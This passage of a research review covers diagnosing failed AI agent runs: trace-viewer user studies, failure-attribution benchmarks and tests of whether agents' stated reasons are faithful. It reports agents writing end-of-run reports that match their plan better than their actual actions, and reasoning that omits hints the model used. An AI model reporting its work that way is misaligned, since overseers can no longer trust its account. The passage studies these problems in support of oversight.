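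The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An experienced engineer may guess what a missing prompt contained, or ask its author. But a model can read a long log in seconds, while a person has to choose what to read. The experts recruited by In and colleagues took about 31 minutes per run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. At that rate, a run of 300 steps would take nearly five hours. A responder may need less time, because the experts had to assess every step and a responder can stop after finding the cause. TraceElephant's runs were also short, averaging 20 to 30 model calls in the two systems for which Chen and colleagues give figures.

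More text can also make a diagnosis worse. Step accuracy was 16.7% when Chen and colleagues revealed the log to the model one step at a time, and 28.1% when they showed it all at once. They suggest the accumulated text became too long for the model to use well. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), a diagnostic method using the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of those tested on short logs, but did worse on medium-length ones.

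Additional evidence can also change which errors an agent makes without reducing how many it makes. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied an AI agent that diagnoses faults in software services. With its full set of tools, the agent identified memory and disk faults more often but delay faults less often. In 84% to 95% of the cases where it got the fault's location wrong, it had considered the true cause and then chosen another.

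A log's organisation can matter as well as its contents. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the diagnosing model the same but turned each log into a map of which steps influenced which, with links back to the original entries. Step accuracy on one part of Who&When rose from 46.4% to 55.2%. TraceElephant's agentic method similarly started from an overview and opened the full inputs only for particular steps. A human responder could do the same if the log keeps every input and the overview makes the right steps easy to find.

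## User studies of summaries and trajectory viewers

Several research groups have built viewers that summarise an agent run or draw it as a diagram, and some have tested them with users. Most participants had not built the agent they were diagnosing, so they are a closer match for responders who never saw the system than the language models that diagnosed the TraceElephant runs.

### How developers diagnose a failed run

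*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of eight people who build multi-agent systems: a startup founder, two product developers and five doctoral students. Their accounts of recent failures shared three stages.

They started by working out how the agents had approached the task as a whole. One developer of a stock analysis system began by checking that it had gathered the news, fetched past prices and combined the two, in that order, because the individual steps made sense only if the order was right. All eight found this stage mentally demanding. One of them often had to work out whether the agents had followed their plan, because the log did not record this.

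Next they searched for the behaviour that caused the failure. They had to read related steps together, even those far apart in the log, because a later step may make up for an earlier failure. Finally, they interpreted the failure in context, since a step that should never have run needs a different repair from a sensible step that went wrong.

The interviewees described systems they had worked on. A responder new to the system has to get through the first stage without knowing the normal order of work.

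### The three layers of a DiLLS summary

DiLLS is a viewer that divides a run into three layers. The layers come from activity theory, a psychological framework that distinguishes a broad activity, the goal-directed actions within it, and the routine operations that carry out those actions.

| Layer | What the reader sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan, why it failed and how the agents revised it; whether each action is completed, failed or not started; where progress stalled | Prompts that ask the agents to report on their plans and progress |
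| Action | The operations within one action, with a short description and result for each | Summaries made afterwards from the record |
| Operation | The log entry for one operation, such as a visit to a web page | The original log, reformatted |

A reader can click a stretch of progress in the top layer to see the operations behind it, and click an operation to see its log entry.

Part of the top layer is the agents' own account, which can be wrong. In one run, the agents recorded progress under a revised plan, but a participant noticed that they had only found the same article as before and again failed to get the information from it. Links to the lower layers let her check the details, and she concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering everything the earlier plan had produced.

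### What twelve developers found with DiLLS

Sheng and colleagues tested the viewer on 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems. Each session began with an explanation of Magentic-One, one of the three systems in TraceElephant. Participants then had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two failed Magentic-One runs. The tasks in these runs came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. One task was to find how many more questions about dogs than about owners appeared in the first table of a 2001 article.

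Every participant used DiLLS for one run and a plain chronological log for the other. Three people read each run in each format.

| | DiLLS | Plain log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per participant | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Failures that all three readers reported | 58% | 20% |
| Failures that only one reader reported | 17% | 50% |

The differences in the number of failures and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with bad plans and skipped actions, which a reader can find only by comparing what the agents intended with what they did. One participant had never realised that agents could skip a planned action.

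Sheng and colleagues asked participants to support each reported failure with evidence, but had no established correct diagnosis for the runs, so it is unclear how many of the failures were real. A responder also needs to find the failure that caused the bad outcome, and a longer list may only add harmless errors. The plain log was DiLLS without its summary views, so the experiment does not show whether DiLLS is better than the commercial log viewers developers already use.

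### Shared reliance on one summary

The higher agreement is also hard to interpret. When three people work separately from a raw log and name the same failure, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because independent mistakes would probably differ. With DiLLS, all three saw the same labels marking actions as completed or failed. A wrong label might lead all three to report a failure that hadn't happened or to miss one that had, since nine of the 12 participants used the labels to decide where to look.

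The measure of agreement was also coarse. Sheng and colleagues describe it as consistency in the types of failure, so two readers who reported different failed operations in the same run may have counted as agreeing. The percentages would fit 7 of 12 items with DiLLS and 2 of 10 without, and with counts that small, a few changed answers would shift the percentages substantially.

A study could measure shared reliance by putting a known mistake in the summary and counting how many readers repeat it. Sheng and colleagues did not try this. Until somebody does, a team that wants a second opinion on a serious failure should have at least one person start from the log instead of the summary.

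### AgentStepper and the record of code changes

The *AgentStepper* study used bugs with known answers. AgentStepper is a debugger for coding agents that shows the harness's conversation with the model beside its conversation with the tools. A language model summarizes each message in a sentence and is instructed to describe only what is new since the previous message. The reader can open the full message or compare two prompts to see what changed.

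AgentStepper also saves the state of the code after every tool call, so a reader can see what each step changed even if the run failed and the agent submitted nothing. While the agent is running, a developer can set breakpoints that pause it before or after a model request or tool call, and edit the message before the run continues. Adding AgentStepper to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

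The study's 12 participants were computer science students and doctoral candidates. None had built the agents, and four knew nothing about agents of this kind. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read the agents' console output and log files in a code editor. Both groups answered 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck repeating the same edit, then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the harnesses of other agents.

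| | AgentStepper | Log files |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 14 questions | 67% | 64% |
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The paper describes the question scores as means in its abstract and as medians in its results section, but the difference is small either way. The AgentStepper group has five members for the bugs because one person already knew the two agents.

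Across both bugs, the success rate was 60% with AgentStepper and 17% with log files. The paper reports a statistically significant difference on each bug, but the groups are very small. Only four people found each bug. Even if the viewer had made no difference, there would have been about a 20% chance that three or more of those four were in the five-person AgentStepper group.

The RepairAgent bug suggests why the viewer may have helped. The agent proposed a fix and the tool reported success, but a fault in the harness kept the change from reaching the code. A reader could see from the saved states that the code was unchanged, even though the log showed a successful edit. For this bug, the viewer's advantage came at least partly from an extra record of what the agent had actually changed, which a better-written summary of the same log would not have supplied.

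Participants worked with recorded runs, so the study tested AgentStepper as a viewer and says little about the value of its breakpoints.

### Editing and rerunning a conversation

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied a more active method. Their tool, AGDebugger, saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can return the agents to an earlier message, edit it and let them continue from there. The restored state is approximate, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

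In the first part of the study, six people with experience of language models diagnosed two failed Magentic-One runs of 71 and 90 messages. They knew the correct answers to the tasks and had 15 minutes for each run. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets or the overview diagram for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before making their first edit.

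Eight other people then received a list of the errors from the first part and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the correct answer. Two succeeded, both by editing early messages. Others struggled because they did not know how the agents worked. For example, some told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites when it could carry out only one task per instruction. Nobody changed an agent's prompt or model, and participants' comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something they did not understand.

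A responder who never saw the system would have the same difficulty. If an edit fails, the diagnosis may be wrong, or the responder may have asked a tool for something it cannot do. A short description of what each agent and tool accepts would help the responder tell which. A successful rerun does not prove that the edit worked, because the model might have succeeded the second time without it.

### Faster and more confident, but not always more accurate

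*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared VibeTrace, a viewer for coding agents, with ordinary logs. VibeTrace draws each action as an icon in a flow diagram, marks failed actions in red and links each icon to the original record. Twenty users of coding agents each saw ten excerpts from real sessions, five in VibeTrace and five as logs. For each excerpt, they answered one multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the logs, taking 100 seconds.

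These questions were easier than a real diagnosis because the answer was always among the options and somewhere in a short excerpt, whereas a responder starts with a complaint and the whole run.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports even larger gains, but its figures warrant caution. The study showed 20 people failures as raw traces, a chatbot's explanation, and a structured report with a diagram and suggested fixes. The ten technical participants identified the root cause with 42%, 68% and 89% accuracy respectively. For the ten from other jobs, such as design and product management, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%. Each person saw only one failure in each format. The paper is also inconsistent, as a table lists one planning failure among 32 while the discussion puts planning failures at 43.8%.

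Results were less encouraging when people had to decide for themselves whether an agent's answer was right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants missed small errors that mattered. One person believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the basket in the browser contained two.

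The second study compared three kinds of summary. People made the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification summary. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface (g = 0.85).

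Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the result still suggests that the higher confidence in the DiLLS study may not reflect better diagnoses. A clear summary can also make people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Who writes the summary

An agent usually ends its run with a report on what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the recorded tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven actions. A language model that saw only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log, counted by type of action.

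A summary can reasonably leave things out, since nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened. But neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so responders can't tell from how much a report covers whether something went wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the plan. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as read, write and execute. C(R, P) is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the plan, and C(R, L) is the same share for the log. The difference is

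repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L).

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but edits the file twice and never runs the tests. If it reports that it read, edited and tested, C(R, P) is 1 and C(R, L) is 2/3, so the repair is 1/3. A positive repair means the report resembles the plan more than the actions.

Reports leaned more towards the plan the further the agent had departed from it, though in general they were no closer to the plan than to the agent's actions. Self-written summaries are therefore least dependable in the runs where a responder most needs to know what changed. The researchers also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their automatic check accepted the agent's claims far more often than a human reader did, and they drew no conclusion from it.

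Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, who questioned the reliability of agents' own summaries and preferred accounts based on observable actions.

A separate system that summarizes the log after the run can compare the plan with the recorded actions and cite a step for each claim. It can still misread the log, and it cannot recover unrecorded events. DiLLS combines both kinds of summary, while AgentStepper makes separate requests to a model for one-sentence descriptions of recorded messages. A responder should be able to see which parts of a summary the acting agent wrote, because "the agent reported that it ran the tests" and "the log contains a test run at step 62" call for different degrees of trust.

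### What a summary for a cold responder needs

These studies support including five things in a summary: the goal, the planned and actual actions, the state the agent left behind, what remains uncertain, and a link from each claim to its source. The table applies these to the invented refund agent, using only what its log contained before anyone checked the payment company's record.

| Part | Entry | Linked source |
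|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete every pending refund, then close the list | The task and standing instructions |
| Planned and actual actions | One refund of €80 was due for order 5512, and the agent requested it twice | Steps 14 and 31 |
| State left behind | The second refund completed, and the shop's balance is €80 short | Steps 31 and 47 |
| Still uncertain | Whether the payment company also paid the first request, which timed out | Step 14 |

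The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports stating the goal, because participants found the most errors with the specification summary. Comparing planned with actual actions helped DiLLS users notice skipped steps. The state the agent left behind should have its own entry because the log wrongly recorded a successful edit in the RepairAgent run and three items in the food order. Where possible, this entry should come from a boundary record.

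The evidence for listing uncertainties is weaker, because no experiment has tested that part separately. Such a list could include whether the agent tested its changes. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula used a timeline viewer to compare one agent's repeated attempts to fix the same bug. In one attempt the agent ran tests after its edits, and in another it made several edits and never tested them. A summary of the second attempt should call the fix untested. Kawamoto and colleagues did not test the viewer on other people.

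*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer that shows which earlier results an agent used in each later step. If a file name from one result appears in a later tool call, the viewer records an exact link. If the two only share similar terms, it records a possible link and keeps it distinct from the exact ones, so a responder can check the doubtful connections first. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps readers.

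Summary entries also have to be short enough to scan. Five researchers tried *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a viewer for software-repair agents. They liked its diagrams but wanted each step to have a brief description instead of a label such as "T0". The study collected only ratings and comments, so it doesn't show whether such descriptions improve diagnosis.

The link should open both what the model received at that step and what it did. In the refund run, a link to step 31 that opened only the tool call would leave out the compacted history that led to the call.

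## Tests of automatic flags and diagnoses

A responder reading a summary still has to decide which of its links to open first. Software can make that choice by flagging a particular step or run. Flags that give a full diagnosis are much less reliable than flags that only show that something happened.

### What a flag can assert

| What the flag asserts | Example from the refund run | Rule or judgement |
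|---|---|---|
| An event | The refund tool timed out at step 14 | A rule, if the log records the event |
| A departure from plan | The agent requested two refunds where the list called for one | A rule if the plan is a list of checkable actions, otherwise a judgement |
| An anomaly | Two refunds for one order are rare in this shop | A rule, once somebody has chosen what counts as normal |
| A cause | The compaction at step 30 led to the second payment | A judgement, unless somebody tests it by replaying the run |

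A program can find timeouts, denied permissions and retries by reading one or two fields in the log. It can find irreversible actions the same way once a developer has listed the tools that perform them. These flags are wrong only if the log or the list is wrong. But a flagged event is not always a fault, because agents often recover from timeouts.

A departure from plan may not be a fault either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan, so an agent may be right to abandon a bad plan. Similarly, an anomaly may not be a fault, and a fault that occurs in every run won't look unusual.

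A claim about cause is the strongest kind a flag can contain, so it needs the most evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests such a claim by having the agent repeatedly choose its action again at the suspect step and measuring how much the outcomes change. Most automatic diagnoses rely on a language model's reading of the log instead of this test.

### Three ways of giving a log to a model

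Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the earlier dataset that Chen and colleagues re-examined, from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then compared three methods:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
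- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it judges that the decisive mistake has occurred.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three newer models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and added its own method. The ranges below cover these three models.

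| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | about 62% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% | 59–61% |
| Binary search | 55–64% | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |

Newer models have therefore not made the simplest method much better at finding the exact step. But a model that read the whole log came within one step of the label in 46% to 47% of runs. A person who opens the flagged step will probably also read the steps next to it, so the exact scores understate how useful such a flag could be. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a window of three steps either side can cover most of a ten-step run.

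DeFA does better by tracing how information moved through the run. The model first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then picks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces their sources and effects, and chooses among those steps. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

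With the same model, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of the longest runs (33 to 130 steps), which are the runs where responders most need a reliable flag.

### TRAIL and the many errors in one run

Who&When asks for one mistake per run, but a real trace usually contains several. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four annotators mark every error they could find in 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software. They found 841 errors, in three groups:

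- **Reasoning errors**, such as an invented fact, a misread tool result, the wrong choice of tool or badly formatted output.
- **System execution errors**, such as a wrong tool definition, a missing access key, a rate limit or a timeout.
- **Planning and coordination errors**, such as losing track of earlier instructions, repeating calls needlessly or drifting from the goal.

A rule can find many of the system execution errors, because a web service that refuses a request returns a standard code, such as 429 for a rate limit or 404 for a missing page. But these errors were rare. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions made up 42% of the total, and most of those take judgement to find.

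The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave both the right location and the right category for 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the software traces. It gave the right location for 55% and 24%, respectively. Three of the eight models could not process the software traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. These scores are from 2025, and later models would probably do better.

Even with a perfect list of errors, a newcomer would still have to work out which one explains the complaint. The traces averaged nearly six errors each, and the annotators rated about 44% of the errors in the output group, which includes formatting mistakes, as low impact. TRAIL's labels help the newcomer find the relevant error because each includes an impact rating and a quotation from the trace.

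### How AgenTracer makes labelled failures

TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, which limits how many failures people can label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling in *AgenTracer*.

1. Counterfactual replay starts from a failed run. A language model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction at the first step, and the software reruns the system from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the next step. The first correction that produces a success identifies the decisive step.
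2. Fault injection starts from a successful run. The software corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and reruns everything after it. If the run now fails, that step becomes the label.

This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems, which the researchers used to train a small model with 8 billion parameters. During training, half of the model's reward depended on naming the right agent. The other half depended on how many steps, d, its answer was from the right one:

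step reward = exp(−d²/2).

An exact answer earned 1, an answer one step away 0.61 and an answer two steps away 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues report in their ICLR 2026 abstract that the trained model beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Its lead over the nearest competitor, Claude Sonnet 4, was much smaller. With the correct answers supplied, it found the right step in 20.7% of runs from hand-built systems, compared with 17.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of two runs out of 58. On automatically assembled systems the scores were 42.9% and 40.7%, and without the correct answers Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead. The results are evidence that a small, cheap model can match a large one from 2025, but weaker evidence that it can diagnose most failures.

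### Datasets that make diagnosis look easy

Fault injection makes the labels certain, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, created 12,326 failures, each by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. Deng and colleagues tested three models on 300 of these failures and found that, when given the whole log, they named the right step in 68% to 72% of cases. The same models were right in 15% to 18% of cases on the original Who&When.

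Shorter runs and labels that are harder to dispute may explain part of the difference. Planted errors can also leave recognisable wording, as Xu and Gao found in their text game. A team choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore give more weight to its results on natural failures.

Test data can also inflate a tool's score if most mistakes occur at the same point in a run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined failures from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Always naming the last step as the mistake was correct in 88% of the runs in one part of the data and 96% in another. A tool that scores 90% on such data may therefore help a responder no more than looking at the last step would.

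### Detecting faults in the surrounding system

An agent can also fail because a tool, a network connection or another service broke. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*When Agentic Executions Fail*, 2026) tested whether models could find such faults from telemetry (the timing, status and content that monitoring software records). They ran five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, and injected ten types of fault. This produced 250 faulty traces, and they added 25 without faults.

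The models received a compact version of each trace, with one line per span showing its status, duration, output size, a short preview and how often an identical call occurred. They had to rank the possible faults and cite spans as evidence. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model tested, ranked the right fault in its top three.

| Injected fault | Visible sign | Found, out of 25 |
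|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | An error status | 24 |
| Timeout between agents | A timeout error | 23 |
| Slow tool | A delay of about 15 seconds | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | An unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Slow reply between agents | A delay mixed with other work | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | Altered content | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | An unexpected tool | 3 |
| Loop | At least three identical calls | 2 |
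| Bypassed guardrail | A "pass" for a forbidden request | 1 |
| Oversized response | Output well above its normal size | 0 |

Its first choice of fault type was correct in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of cases and got both right in 22%. It recognised 22 of the 25 fault-free traces. The study did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

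The result for loops suggests that some flags should not come from a language model. Every loop trace contained at least three calls with the same tool and input, which the researchers confirmed with a rule when they built the dataset. A program that counted identical calls would have found all 25 traces, but the model found two. Such a program would also flag harmless repetition, as in one trace where the software that connected the agents checked an event queue 1,591 times with identical calls.

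Other faults were hard to detect without a normal run for comparison. When a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, was also given a fault-free run of the same task, its detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. The comparison did not help with bypassed guardrails, because the guardrail recorded "pass" in the normal run too. A responder will rarely have such a closely matched run, but may have last week's successful run of the same scheduled job.

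A diagnosis can also change when requested again. In a second test, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its first choice in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Testing whether a diagnosis repairs the run

In October 2026, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested 13 recent models without relying on labels. Each model read a failed run from a simulated online shop and chose one step and one replacement action. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway, Canale and Soulis also reran it with its original action:

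causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

Across 62 failures averaging 66 steps, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 48.4, GPT-6 Astra at 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 36.1. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

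These results are more encouraging than the scores on Who&When, but the tasks were different. All the failures came from small models that had repeatedly failed the same task in one simulated shop. A repair can also succeed without identifying where the trouble began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed, but a responder would have to find step 5 to learn why the agent got the amount wrong.

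Agreement between models may help indicate how far to trust an answer. Replacements at the step most other models chose had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 at other steps. The failures differed in difficulty, so part of that gap may come from easy cases on which the models tended to agree.

### Why most flags may be wrong

If faults are rare, most of the flags from even an accurate detector can be wrong. Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 steps in a day, and 20 of those steps are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones would produce 18 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

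In general, if p is the share of steps that are faulty, c the share of faults caught and w the share of sound steps wrongly marked, then

share of flags that are right = c·p ÷ (c·p + w·(1 − p)).

To be right half the time, the flag in this example could wrongly mark only about 0.18% of sound steps. Catching the two missed faults without reducing the false flags would barely help, since false flags would still outnumber true ones ten to one.

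The same flag would have high precision on a dataset with many faults. In TRAIL, 575 of the 1,987 spans contain an error, and at that rate about 95% of the flags would be right. A team can't judge how a flag will perform in production from its precision on such a dataset.

A responder is in a better position than someone monitoring every run, because the responder already knows the run failed. If one step in a failed run of 50 is faulty, the same flag correctly marks 0.9 steps and wrongly marks about one, on average. Nearly half of the marked steps are faulty, and the responder has only one or two to check.

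Canale and Soulis also tested live monitoring, where this advantage disappears. Five models watched 87 runs without knowing how they would end, and could step in once before an irreversible action such as a refund or an email. They stepped in on nearly all of the 62 failing runs, and on between one and eight of the 25 that would have succeeded. But 71% of the test runs failed. If only 1% of runs fail in production, and a monitor catches every failure but also interrupts one in 25 successful runs, about 20% of its interruptions will be justified. If it interrupts eight in 25, about 3% will be.

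### When a wrong flag misleads a newcomer

The main danger of a false flag is anchoring, where the responder accepts the flagged step as the cause and interprets the rest of the log to fit. Someone who knows the system may notice that the explanation is implausible, but a newcomer has no expectations to compare it with. A false flag takes little time to check if the responder then moves on.

Two studies of people offer indirect evidence that a wrong flag could mislead responders. The engineers Allspaw studied began with the explanation that came to mind most easily, and a flag supplies one before the responder has read anything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Neither study tested the effect of a deliberately wrong flag.

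The AgenTracer experiments provide direct evidence that wrong diagnoses can mislead agents. When a multi-agent system received feedback on its failures from an older method called CRITIC, the system's accuracy on one set of tasks fell by 4.9% after the second round and 5.5% after the third.

In one ReplayRCA case, a diagnosis one step away from the mistake made the outcome worse. An agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26, and all five attempts failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund. A flag one step away from the mistake may therefore be good enough only for someone who reads the surrounding steps before acting.

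One reply to the worry about anchoring is that responders can check a flag that cites its evidence. In a run that Deng and colleagues describe, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. DeFA flagged step 16, where the agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison even though the table it retrieved at step 12 listed the film in tenth place. Someone who has never seen the system can confirm the error by reading those two entries.

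But a citation does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The models in the telemetry study had to cite spans, and even the best one named the wrong component in more than two thirds of cases. The cited evidence may also be real but not show the cause. In an AgenTracer example, a system gave the wrong answer when asked to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. One model blamed a code execution error at step 6. That error did occur, but the cause was at step 2, where an agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date. A responder who checked only whether the step 6 error had occurred would have confirmed the wrong diagnosis. The flag also needs to show how the step led to the failure, so that the responder can check the connection.

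The evidence cited with a flag can't help responders with a fault that was never flagged. The models in the telemetry study usually classified a bypassed guardrail as no fault, and a responder new to the system may assume that software checked an unflagged step and found no problem. A list of the checks that ran would at least show the responder which kinds of fault no check covered.

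## Tests of whether an agent's stated reasons can be trusted

How far an agent's stated reason explains its action depends on when the model wrote the reason and what it left out. A responder who has no flag to follow, or doubts the one they have, will probably want to start with these reasons because they are easy to read. In the refund run, the agent might have written "Order 5512 is still pending, so I will complete it" just before it paid a second time, and a responder could take that sentence as a full explanation of the payment.

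### Reasons before, with and after an action

| Stated reason | What it could be evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | What the model had picked out and planned, because this text was in front of it when it chose the action | It may omit something that influenced the choice |
| A rationale logged with the action, such as a "reason" field in a tool call | What the agent committed itself to doing, which software can compare with the call | It may justify a choice the model had already made |
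| An answer to a question after the run | A possible explanation to test | The model may be working it out from the log, as the responder is |

A model writes from left to right, so a "reason" field that comes after the tool's arguments can't have influenced them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that even plans and rationales may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

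Asking an agent for its reasons can also change what it does, because the request becomes part of the model's input. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which asking models to explain their reasoning cut performance by as much as 36% on tasks that suit quick, intuitive answers. A team that adds a "reason" field to a working agent should therefore retest the agent.

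Answers given afterwards are the weakest of the three, because they may not describe the process that produced the action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such self-reports as weak evidence, and models' explanations have misled investigators in real incidents. A responder can still get something useful by asking for facts they can check. "Which tool result gave the refund's status?" is a better question than "Why did you pay twice?", because the responder can open the result and read the status.

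### How researchers test faithfulness

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from whether a person can follow the text, whether it covers all the reasoning needed, and whether it matches the final output. A stated reason can be clear, seem complete and match the action, and still be unfaithful.

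The usual test changes one factor and leaves everything else alone:

1. Run the model with and without the factor, such as a hint or a different tool result.
2. Keep the cases in which the action changes.
3. Check whether the stated reasons in those cases mention the factor.

The result is a rate:

mention rate = cases where the reasons mention the factor ÷ cases where the factor changed the action.

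In the refund example, an experimenter could change "refund pending" to "outcome unknown" in the input at step 31. Suppose the action changes in 40 of 100 pairs of runs, and the reasons mention the refund's status in 30 of those. The mention rate is 75%, and in the other ten cases someone reading the reasons would not learn what changed the action. Some pairs would differ by chance even with identical inputs, so the experimenter also has to measure how often that happens.

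According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study found that models mentioned a hint they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Those models were answering test questions, so the figure may not hold for agents carrying out tasks.

Another test cuts the agent's reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) applied it to robots whose models write several reasoning steps before each movement. The researchers stopped the reasoning after a given step, made the model choose an action, and measured how far that action was from the one the model chose after completing all the steps. A large distance means that the later reasoning affected the movement. With no reasoning at all, the distance was small, probably because the underlying model had first learned to act without reasoning.

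Cutting the agent's written reasoning short shows whether it influenced the action, while the hint test shows whether it left something out. Reasoning can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent may act on what it wrote but omit the hint that led it there.

### What the tests found in agents

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents based on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, that had to decide whether to move a file. The cases came in pairs that were identical except for whether the file was locked. In some pairs, the lock also changed once before the decision, so the agent had to work out whether the file was currently locked.

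Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated state. It moved the file in 17 cases where the file was now locked and in only 4 where it was now unlocked. When the model wrote its own reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. The researchers then gave the model reasoning that disagreed with the history, and its action followed the reasoning. For a responder, this means that a false statement written just before an action may well have been the action's immediate cause. The statement may itself have an earlier cause, such as a misleading tool result.

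*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined separately whether agents' reasoning matched their stated decisions and whether those decisions matched their actions. The agents played poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action for comparison. When agents put their decision on a separate labelled line, the decision contradicted their action in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

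When a simple program instead searched the free text for the decision, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these apparent contradictions were search errors, because the agents mentioned several possible actions before choosing one. A responder who skims long reasoning could make the same mistake. A separate decision line avoids it, although DeepSeek-Reasoner produced one in only 62% of its responses.

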